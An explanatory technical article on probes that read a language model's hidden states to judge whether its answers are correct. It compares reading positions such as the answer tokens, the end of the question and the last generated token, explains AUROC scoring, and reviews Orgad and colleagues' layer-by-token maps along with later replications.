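# Reading a language model's correctness from its answer tokens and middle layers

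## What a correctness probe reads, and where it can read it

A correctness probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and estimates whether the answer the model just gave is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text is often a poor guide to correctness, and the internal vectors can be a better one. Since about 2022, researchers have trained probes that separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Once trained, a probe needs no search engine or second model to check an answer.

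A model computes hundreds or thousands of these vectors for a single answer, and a probe normally reads just one. Which one it reads matters a good deal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the correctness signal was strongest at the tokens that carry the answer itself, which earlier probes had mostly skipped.

### The grid of hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Orgad and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" Suppose a model responds, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an old river city with a large insurance industry." If the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits Hartford into "Hart" and "ford", the response has 18 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop.

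The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. A layer takes a linear projection of the token's current vector as input and adds its output back to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this changing vector the token's residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

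The hidden state $h_{l,t}$ is the vector the model holds for token $t$ after layer $l$. One response yields a grid of hidden states, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) probed two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. In either model, the 18 tokens about Hartford would produce 576 hidden states, or about 2.4 million numbers. A probe on one state reads 4,096 of them.

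Studies differ in the vector they take from a cell of the grid. Orgad and colleagues read the MLP output rather than the full residual stream, after preliminary comparisons showed that the choice made no significant difference.

### What each position can contain

Five places in the example recur in the research, and each has a name.

| Reading position | Token in the example | Text that its hidden state can depend on |
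|---|---|---|
| End-of-question token | "?" | The question |
| First exact answer token | "Hart" | The question and the response as far as "Hart" |
| Last exact answer token | "ford" | The question and the response as far as "Hartford" |
| Post-answer token | "," | The same, plus the comma |
| Last generated token | "." | The question and the whole response |

With a chat model, a few formatting tokens often follow the question mark, and the end-of-question token is then the last of those.

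The exact answer tokens are the ones that determine whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. The tokens of "Hartford" qualify because replacing it with "Boston" would make the response wrong, whereas replacing "old" with "handsome" would not affect correctness. Wrong responses also have exact answer tokens, so if the model had answered "New Haven", they would be the tokens of "New Haven".

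To find the answer tokens automatically, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the known right answer, or for one of the allowed answers where the task had a fixed set. If that found nothing, they asked an instruction-tuned model to copy out the short answer, gave it up to five tries, and checked that its output appeared in the response. They dropped questions where this failed, so that a failed extraction could not become a clue that the answer was wrong. In a separate trial on 1,000 trivia questions, four models each extracted the answers from their own responses and succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

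The right-hand column of the table follows from causal attention. In the decoder described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention computes a score for how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A mask sets the score to minus infinity for every $j$ later than $i$, which makes the weight exactly zero. The same mask applies in every layer, so information from later tokens can't reach earlier ones through higher layers either. As *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) points out, adding a token to a sequence then leaves the representations of the old tokens unchanged. For example, the state at "ford" is the same whether the response stops there or continues for a page.

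This is a hard limit for a probe at the end-of-question token. Suppose the model answers the Connecticut question ten times with some randomness in its word choice, and writes Hartford seven times and New Haven three times. The state at "?" is the same vector in all ten runs, so a probe that reads it must give all ten responses the same score, at best an estimate of the seven-in-ten chance of success. Orgad and colleagues make this objection to reading at the prompt. The objection is weaker when the model always picks the most probable next token, because the prompt then determines the response and a good forecast of correctness is possible in principle. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) worked under that condition in *No Answer Needed*, but their probe still forecasts correctness from a state the model computed before writing any of the answer.

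The limit also applies inside the answer. The model's state at "Hart" is the same whether the next token makes it Hartford or Hartland, a small Connecticut town, though only Hartford is the capital. By the last exact answer token, the model has produced the full answer.

Causal attention lets later positions, such as the full stop at the end, draw on "Hartford", but attention heads may not copy the relevant information that far.

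### Training a probe and scoring it

The idea of fitting a linear classifier to a network's inner layers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For correctness, the usual form is

$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top h_{l,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight from $\theta$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Training changes only $\theta$ and $b$, not the language model.

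A still simpler version needs no optimization at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the states that preceded right answers, average those that preceded wrong ones, and take the difference, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. With $\mu$ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new state is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

which is how far the state lies from the midpoint along the line that joins the averages. If so crude a rule works, the information must lie along a single direction, and the probe can hardly have worked it out for itself.

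To make the labels, researchers have the model answer thousands of questions with known answers. They mark each response 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, typically counting it as correct if the known answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. When this matching is unreliable, as Orgad and colleagues found on one of their datasets, researchers have a language model compare the response with the known answer instead.

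A probe trained on one layer and token applies only to that layer and token, so comparing positions means training a separate probe for each combination. Researchers usually choose the layer using data kept separate from the final test. For example, *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, sweeps the layers at the final token and keeps the one that scores best on held-out examples.

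Researchers almost always measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

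AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no cut-off between "right" and "wrong". A probe that ranks sentences decently can still have low accuracy if its cut-off is badly placed. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The probe on layer 28 of 32 had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% with a cut-off of 0.5. Their method called about 70% of the sentences true, when fewer than half were. Moving the cut-off to 0.88, which they tuned on some of the sentences, raised accuracy to 71% on the rest. A good AUROC does not indicate where to put the cut-off in practice.

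### Where earlier probes read

Most early probes read a model's activations at the end of the text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without labels, using only the requirement that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. By default they used the last token in the last layer "for simplicity", though they noticed that middle layers sometimes worked best. Azaria and Mitchell compared five of the 32 layers but read only the final word of each statement. Their classifier was a small network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. They listed reading all the words of a statement as future work.

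Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose where to probe by swapping hidden states between a true and a false statement to see which ones affected whether the model labeled a statement true or false. Based on the results, they read the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, at layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. Another reason to avoid the final word was that hidden states there sometimes grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. A probe that reads answer tokens could similarly learn which answers tend to be right rather than whether a particular answer is right.

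Reading the last token made sense for short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", where the full stop comes directly after the word that decides whether the statement is true. Orgad and colleagues note that many earlier studies of generated answers prompted for short answers or cut generation to a single token, which also keeps the last token close to the answer. The habit then carried over to longer responses, where the last token is no longer close to the answer. In the response about Hartford, the full stop comes eleven tokens after "ford", following a mention of the insurance industry.

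The other established position is the last token of the prompt. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) added an extra output to a model to estimate the probability that the model can answer a question correctly, and trained and read that output at this token. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the same position in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The two common choices for what a probe reads are still the last token and the average over all response tokens, according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), a paper about programming tasks.

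### Readable is not the same as used

If a probe at "ford" reaches an AUROC of 0.85, someone with labelled examples can use the state there to sort right answers from wrong ones. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information in its own predictions, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of probing, treats this as the method's main limitation.

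The experiments that Belinkov reviews suggest that a model only sometimes uses the information a probe finds, and probe accuracy alone cannot show whether it does. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probes relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until little of the property remained. Deleting a property that had been easy to read often did little harm to the model's word prediction. Giulianelli and colleagues instead used a probe to shift a model's states towards the right grammatical number, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

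A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with correctness. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass the tests. A probe could do well just by picking up length, so the study also ran its probe on hidden states after subtracting everything that length linearly explained. Training on shuffled labels is another check, which shows how much of a probe's fit could come from memorization. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 86% accuracy on its training data with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so memorization could account for only part of its fit.

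A negative probe result needs as much caution as a positive one. If a linear probe finds no correctness signal at the last generated token, the information may still be there in a form that no single direction captures. The result does show that a linear probe can't read the signal from that position, which is enough for someone choosing where to put a detector. Testing whether the model itself uses the signal requires causal interventions, in which researchers change the states or block attention between tokens and measure the effect on the output.

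## Testing every layer and token of an answer

Most probing studies choose a reading position in advance or compare a few. Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, from the last token of the question to the last token of the response. They released the study as a preprint in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

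### Four models, ten tasks and one kind of probe

The models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow requests. All four have 32 layers. The ten datasets test different skills. Only some have a fixed list of possible answers, so the method for finding the answer in a response depends on the dataset.

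| Dataset | Task for the model | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | Open |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts, from memory | Open |
| HotpotQA with context | Answer such questions with Wikipedia text in the prompt | Open |
| Natural Questions with context | Answer real Google queries with Wikipedia text in the prompt | Open |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a given character | Open |
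| Math | Solve short arithmetic word problems | Open |
| Winobias | Decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to | Two |
| Winogrande | Decide which of two things a pronoun refers to | Two |
| NLI | Judge whether a premise supports, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis | Three |
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive or negative | Two |

Most datasets provided 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. Winobias provided about 1,500 of each, and Math about 2,000 and 650.

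Orgad and colleagues gave the models either no instruction or a brief one and let them answer at length. For IMDB only, they added one example because the models otherwise did not use the permitted labels. The models always generated the most probable next token, so each question had one response. Orgad and colleagues left out refusals because these were easy to classify as wrong without a probe.

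Each probe was a logistic regression fitted with the default settings of the scikit-learn software library, which include a penalty on large weights. Other settings made no significant difference. A probe on one of these models has 4,096 weights, and setting aside a fifth of the Math training questions leaves about 1,600 responses to fit them. A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels, so its training score means very little and it has to be judged on new questions.

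### The shape of the map

The result is a heat map with a row for each layer, a column for each token position, and an AUROC in each cell. Because responses differ in length, some columns must represent a token's role in the response instead of its fixed place in the text. For example, the column for the last exact answer token includes the seventh token of the response about Hartford and perhaps the thirtieth token of a longer response.

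The map for the instruction-tuned Mistral model shows a strong signal just after the prompt. The signal weakens as the response begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again towards the end but stays below that peak. Middle to later layers often gave the best results. On TriviaQA, the best probes reached 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the last exact answer token and 0.71 at the last generated token.

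Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. Why the signal then fades is less clear. The tokens of "The capital of Connecticut is" can draw on everything in the question, and because the model always picks the most probable token, the question already determines the answer. The information needed to forecast correctness is therefore still available to the model at those tokens, but a linear probe reads it less well from the states there.

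Part of the drop might also come from token positions that don't match across responses. Every state in the answer column comes from the end of an answer, but a column that counts tokens from the end of the response, such as the second-to-last, may hold part of a name in one response and an ordinary word in another. A single set of weights must work for all of these states, which could lower the column's score even if each state carried a clear signal.

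The pattern held for nearly all the datasets and models. Orgad and colleagues printed the maps for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and put those for the other three models in their code repository. Among the exceptions was the base Mistral model on NLI, where the probe at the end of the question beat the one at the answer. Similar maps for two datasets also don't mean that the probes detected the same thing. The probe in each cell has its own weights, and when Orgad and colleagues tested probes from one dataset on another, they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

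### Finding the answer in the response

Finding the peak requires knowing which tokens are the answer. Orgad and colleagues define the answer without regard to later text, so if a model writes "Hartford" and changes its answer to "New Haven" two sentences later, the tokens of "Hartford" still count as the answer.

No program applies this definition directly, because it would have to try replacements for every token and judge each altered response. Orgad and colleagues used the definition only to check their automatic extraction by hand. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the extraction uses simple rules. For open tasks, it searches the text for the known right answer and, if that fails, uses the instruction-tuned model Mistral-7B-instruct. The model had worked examples in its prompt and could write "NO ANSWER".

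A program then matches the answer to tokens and picks out four of them: the one before the answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the one after it. There is no separate token before an answer that starts the response or after one that ends it.

On the open tasks, this switch of method could let a probe score well without detecting correctness. Whether a response contains the known right answer usually determines both its correctness label and whether the text search succeeds. The text search therefore locates nearly all the right answers, while the instruction-tuned model locates nearly all the wrong ones. If the two methods mark the end of an answer differently, the last exact answer token will tend to be a different kind of token in right responses than in wrong ones, and a probe could pick up that difference.

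For example, suppose the text search stops at "Hartford" while the instruction-tuned model tends to copy a fuller phrase, such as "New Haven, Connecticut". Many wrong answers would then end in the name of a state, and a probe that responds to state names would look like a good error detector. The wording of answers can vary a lot. Orgad and colleagues ran one arithmetic problem 30 times and list the answers. The right answer, 95, appears 14 times as a bare number, but the wrong ones include "3 years before the 200th anniversary" and "203 years after it was built".

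Dropping the questions without a valid extraction does not change where the remaining answers begin and end. The dropped responses are also almost all wrong, because the text search succeeds on any response that contains the right answer. The wrong responses that remain are therefore the ones whose answers were easier to extract. Probably few questions were dropped, because extraction rarely failed in the trial where each model processed its own responses. But that trial's success rates cover right and wrong responses together, so failures could still be concentrated among the wrong ones.

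Orgad and colleagues note that an instruction-tuned model could extract every answer, right or wrong, but they chose the mixed procedure because it was more efficient. A simple control would be to run one extractor on all the responses, without showing it the right answer, and then retrain the probes. If the peak stayed as high on the same questions, the method of locating answers would not be the cause. A quicker check would be to run the extractor on only the right responses and count how often its answer ends on the same token as the text search's. Neither check appears in the study, and no published critique seems to have raised the problem.

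The evidence suggests that the peak would remain without this leak. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, the same rules can find both right and wrong answers, so the leak can't occur, yet the peak is just as clear. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on Winobias, the score was 0.92 at the answer token and 0.82 at the last generated token.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the other evidence in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a study of where correctness signals come from. They instructed GPT-4o to extract the answer from every response, whether or not the answer was correct. In one example from their prompt, the response says Thomas Edison invented the telephone, and the proper output is "Thomas Edison". They checked the extractions by hand and found 96.6% accurate.

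Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes at the last exact answer token, using two of the base models and two of the datasets that Orgad and colleagues used. Their AUROC was lower on TriviaQA (0.78 against 0.82 for Llama-3-8B and 0.78 against 0.84 for Mistral-7B) but higher on HotpotQA (0.82 against 0.81 and 0.84 against 0.80). A serious leak in the earlier procedure should have made the earlier scores higher on both datasets. The comparison is rough, because Luo and colleagues sampled only 2,000 training questions per dataset, which may explain their lower scores on TriviaQA. GPT-4o can also answer many trivia questions itself, so whether an answer is correct may affect how it extracts that answer. I still expect the leak, if there is one, to account for a small part of the peak.

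In practice there is no known right answer to search for, so a detector has to find the answer tokens some other way. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) says that locating the exact answer requires either the right answer or a second model. As a simpler substitute, it reads the last token of the first sentence, where models often state the answer. Using a second model would also conflict with the task that Orgad and colleagues set themselves, which rules out additional language models. In one trial they had each model extract its own answers, which avoids this conflict, and they suggest training a small dedicated extractor for real use.

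Another option is a single probe that runs over the whole response and responds only at the answer. Orgad and colleagues didn't test one. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *try training token level probes*, they trained and evaluated a separate probe for each position. The commenter predicts that good performance would still depend on finding the answer token first. There is some evidence that a model can learn to find it without token-level labels. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), an encoder trained this way gave its largest weight to a token inside the right answer in 167 of 232 correct TriviaQA responses. A random token would land there 3.9% of the time. The test covered only correct responses, so it doesn't show how well the encoder finds wrong answers.

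### Choosing the best cell

A map with only ten columns requires 320 probes for each model and dataset. Some of them will score well by luck, so the highest score tends to overstate how well that probe works.

Suppose all 32 layers at one position had a true AUROC of 0.80, and a researcher measured each on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. Each measurement would have a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 measurements would be about 0.02 too high on average. With 400 responses, roughly the number available for validation in Math, the excess would be closer to 0.05. The real excess would be smaller because neighboring layers hold similar states, so their errors tend to be correlated.

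Orgad and colleagues kept this luck out of their main results. For each random seed, they split the training questions 80 to 20, fitted the probes on the larger part, and chose the best layer for each token on the smaller part. They then scored the chosen probe on separate test questions, resampling these to see how much the score varied. They do not specify which questions, or how many, they used for the map itself, so its brightest cell may look slightly better than it is. But the best cell in every column is chosen from the same 32 layers, so selection should raise all the columns by similar amounts and could hardly produce a gap of 0.14 between the answer and the last generated token on TriviaQA.

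Orgad and colleagues also selected the layer and token when they tested transfer between datasets. They chose the pair that worked best on the target dataset, then trained probes there on the other datasets. Someone facing a new task without labels could not make that choice, so the weak transfer in these tests, if anything, overestimates how well the probes would transfer to such a task.

Fixing the layer in advance avoids the problem and may lower AUROC only slightly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, averaged the states of all the answer tokens at a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. This was the best layer for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B the best was layer 16 of 32, and reading layer 21 instead lowered AUROC by only 0.013. *DECK* (2026) also found little difference between layers at the last response token of Llama-3-8B-instruct,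 with AUROC between 0.70 and 0.74 at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Its test set had about 250 TriviaQA responses, too few to rank layers with such similar scores.

### Partial replications

No later study appears to have repeated the full map on the same kind of questions. Several have covered parts of it, with mixed results.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the early decline in a study that probed seven models just before the first output token and at the next four positions. AUROC fell from 0.630 before any output to 0.601 at the last position for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.663 to 0.580 for Pythia-1.4B. The smallest models, with fewer than 400 million parameters, peaked later or showed no signal. These positions include the answer only when the response gives it almost immediately, so the study tests the decline better than it tests the peak at the answer.

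*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) contains maps of layers against positions for newer models that reason at length before they act, including Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The strongest probes were again in middle to late layers. On When2Call, a benchmark about when to call an outside tool, the signal was strong before generation and dipped 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning. On a second tool-calling benchmark, it also dipped early but then recovered. These maps closely resemble the earlier one, but they cover tool calling rather than factual recall and have no column for a short answer like "Hartford".

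*DRIFT* (2026) found no dip. Its detector for Qwen2.5-7B read the question and a growing share of the response on multi-step problems from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. AUROC rose steadily, by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the response and the full response. This is compatible with the map, because a detector that keeps everything it has read can retain the early signal while individual tokens become less informative.

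The peak itself has had the least direct testing. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) searched hidden states and three other kinds of internal signal in Qwen3.5-9B, making every design choice on validation data. They found the usable signal concentrated in the answer, whether or not the prompt included retrieved passages. But they count everything the model generates as the "answer", so their result places the signal mostly in the response rather than the question, without separating the tokens that decide correctness from the rest of the response.

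Liu and colleagues also rebuilt the detector of Orgad and colleagues as a baseline. On questions like those in its training data, answered from memory, it reached an AUROC of 0.795, the same as their version of Azaria and Mitchell's detector. It scored lower than that detector on all three datasets kept out of training. Judging by the map, Azaria and Mitchell's method should have done worse, because it reads the end of the text. But it also uses a small neural network, while Orgad and colleagues use a linear probe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the position.

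## Comparing reading positions, and why the usual choices lose signal

A fair comparison of reading positions keeps the model, the questions and the kind of probe fixed and changes only the token the probe reads. Orgad and colleagues made this comparison for four models and ten datasets. The table gives the AUROC values for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

| Dataset | End-of-question token | Last exact answer token | Last generated token | Gain of answer over last generated |
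|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Winogrande | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| NLI | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
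| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

Probes at the answer token scored higher than probes at the last generated token on every dataset, by 0.10 on average. On TriviaQA, the probe at the answer token ranks a wrong answer above a right one in 15% of pairs, about half as often as the probe at the last generated token, which does so in 29%.

The other three models each gained 0.08 to 0.10 on average, but their gains varied more across datasets. The base Llama-3-8B went from 0.59 to 0.91 on Winobias, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained almost nothing on TriviaQA (0.81 to 0.83) or on Natural Questions with context (0.77 to 0.78). Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the answer token scored below the last generated token twice, both times on Movies with a base model (0.78 against 0.79 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 against 0.82 for Llama-3-8B). It scored below the end-of-question token once,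 on NLI with Mistral-7B (0.84 against 0.88).

The probe doesn't have to read the last answer token exactly. On tasks with open answers, probing the token after the answer usually scored within 0.02 of probing the last answer token, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On tasks with a fixed list of labels, reading past the answer could lower the score more. With the base Mistral model on IMDB, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 when the probe moved one token past the label.

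### Token probabilities at the answer

Orgad and colleagues also tested confidence scores that need no training, such as the lowest logit among all response tokens. Restricting this score to the answer tokens often helped. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, its performance rose from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA, from 0.51 to 0.71 on Math and from 0.61 to 0.77 on HotpotQA. Because the score uses no probe or hidden states, these gains can't come from a quirk of probe training.

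The base Mistral model scored 0.80 on TriviaQA with or without the restriction. On the two pronoun tasks, the restriction lowered the instruction-tuned Mistral model's score from 0.59 to 0.53 on Winobias and from 0.61 to 0.48 on Winogrande. These scores may have dropped because both candidate answers appear in the prompt, so a model can copy either with high confidence.

For base models answering trivia questions, the probe may not be worth training. The lowest probability among the answer tokens scored 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3-8B, while the probes at the answer scored 0.84 and 0.82. The probe was clearly better only for the instruction-tuned models, where it scored 0.85 against 0.74 for Mistral and 0.83 against 0.79 for Llama.

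Two results for the base Mistral model on NLI look wrong. The average logit of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93, higher than every probe on that dataset, while their average probability had an AUROC of 0.02. An AUROC of 0.02 means that reversing the score would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and a model's confidence is unlikely to be that misleading. Answer length in tokens could explain both results. The later tokens of a long word are close to certain, which raises the average probability of longer answers, and right and wrong answers may have differed in length. Orgad and colleagues don't discuss these values. Until someone explains them, the probe's AUROC of 0.84 at the answer on the same dataset is also hard to interpret, because a probe could detect the same difference in length.

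### Reading before the answer exists

A probe at the end of the question can only forecast whether the answer will be correct, and when the model samples its answers, chance limits the AUROC of even a perfect forecast. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. A probe that always identified the correct half would reach an AUROC of only 0.70. With chances of 90% and 10%, the maximum would be 0.90. This position therefore works best when questions split cleanly into those the model can answer and those it can't.

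Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, measured the loss of signal on multiple-choice questions with Qwen 3.5 4B by comparing the last token of the prompt with the last token of the generated answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.63 at the last prompt token to 0.83 at the last answer token. On BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks, it rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

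Part of that gap comes from fine-tuning the model so that both states would predict correctness, which helped the later state much more. Fine-tuning raised AUROC on MedQA by 0.12 for the state after the answer, but by at most 0.04 on any task for the state at the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the gap on MedQA was therefore about 0.1, close to the average difference in the tables of Orgad and colleagues.

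The gap also depends on what makes a question hard. Alkiek and colleagues trained a separate text classifier on only the wording of the question, and it reached 0.74 on BBH but just 0.53 on MedQA. The wording of a BBH question reveals much of its difficulty, so a probe at the prompt can use that information, but the wording of a medical question is little help in predicting whether this particular model knows the fact.

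An early reading is still useful when generating an answer takes a lot of compute. Alkiek and colleagues also ran a system that could choose among four sizes of the same model. Although the prompt probe was the weaker of the two probes, skipping the sizes it predicted would fail made the system 6.3 points more accurate on MedQA at a similar speed.

The ceiling doesn't apply to the results of Orgad and colleagues, whose models always picked the most probable token. Even so, the answer token did better than the end-of-question token in 39 of the 40 combinations.

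### Reading after the text has moved on

Training pushes a model to predict the next token, and at the end of a response that mostly means predicting whether to stop or start another sentence. The state at the last generated token therefore doesn't have to keep a readable record of whether a name eleven tokens earlier was right, even though it can draw on the whole response and could in principle be at least as informative as the state at the answer token.

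*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* provides a good test of this explanation. It compares the last generated token with the last token of the first sentence, using a small neural network as the probe. The prompts included an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, and generation stopped after 30 tokens. The table shows average AUROC over five question-answering datasets.

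| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.790 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.786 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The Mistral model usually stopped soon after its first sentence, so the two positions were often the same or nearly the same, and it gained little. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most, and it often kept writing until it hit the token limit. For example, when asked where in Missouri a radio station is, it answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated this in a full sentence, and hit the limit partway through repeating it again. The probe at the last token therefore read from the middle of an unfinished sentence.

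In another example, the Llama model was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It began with "No", then described both as American and concluded that the answer was yes. A probe at the end of such a response may be measuring the correctness of a different answer from the one the label refers to.

Cutting the text after the first sentence also helped methods that don't use hidden states. A confidence score based on the token probabilities of ten sampled answers rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues also found gains when they restricted token scores to the answer.

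The two studies disagree about which model loses more at the end. On TriviaQA, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* found a gain of 0.13 for Llama and 0.03 for Mistral. Orgad and colleagues, who used slightly older versions of both models and let them write freely, found 0.02 for Llama and 0.14 for Mistral. If the loss were a fixed property of each model, the order should have been the same in both studies. It more likely depends on how much the model writes after the answer, which changes with the prompt and the length limit. Breaking the results down by response length would settle the question, but neither study does this.

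Results can also depend on which token comes last. For the base Mistral model on Winobias, AUROC was 0.65 at the last generated token and 0.84 at the token just before it. On Winogrande, moving back one token raised AUROC from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.66. A neighboring token is worth trying when the reading has to come from near the end of a response.

The last token works well when the answer comes at the end. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, compared four readings in Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used two sets of questions with short factual answers and one set where the model reasons before answering yes or no. The last generated token was the best reading for both models on all three sets.

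On TriviaQA, for example, the probe for Alpaca-7B scored 0.85 at the last generated token, 0.82 when it took the maximum of each number over all tokens, 0.78 at the least probable token and 0.60 at the end of the prompt. For Llama-7B, the scores ranged only from 0.75 to 0.78. These are averages over all layers, so the best single layer may have done better. Suresh and colleagues did not test the answer tokens separately, but with such short answers the last token would often have been an answer token or close to one.

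### Averaging over the response

Averaging the states of all the response tokens always includes the answer, but it includes every other token too. Applying a linear probe to the average state gives the same result as applying it to each token and averaging the scores, so in the running example "insurance industry" counts for as much as "Hartford".

A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers at a single token follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

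$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to $d \approx 1.47$.

Now average that token's score with the scores of 15 others that carry no information about correctness and vary independently by the same amount. The distance between the centers shrinks by a factor of 16, because only one of the 16 scores differs between right and wrong answers. The random variation shrinks too, but only by $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The new separation is

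$$d' = \frac{d/16}{1/\sqrt{16}} = \frac{d}{4} \approx 0.37,$$

and AUROC falls to about 0.60. With only three uninformative tokens it would be 0.70, and with one it would be 0.77. Short responses therefore lose much less, which fits a 2026 result, covered below, that averaging does as well on short answers.

Real responses break these assumptions in ways that mostly favor averaging. Most importantly, the other tokens usually carry some signal. If each of the 15 had an AUROC of 0.60 and their errors were independent, the average would reach 0.89, better than the answer token alone. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because the tokens of one response share a topic and a style. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.1, the average's AUROC would drop to 0.78.

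The calculation also assumes that the probe keeps the weights that suit the answer token. A probe trained on averages can't count one token more than another, but it can learn a direction in which ordinary words vary little, which makes the answer stand out more. A loss as large as the one in the example is therefore more likely when someone trains a probe at one token and then applies it to all of them.

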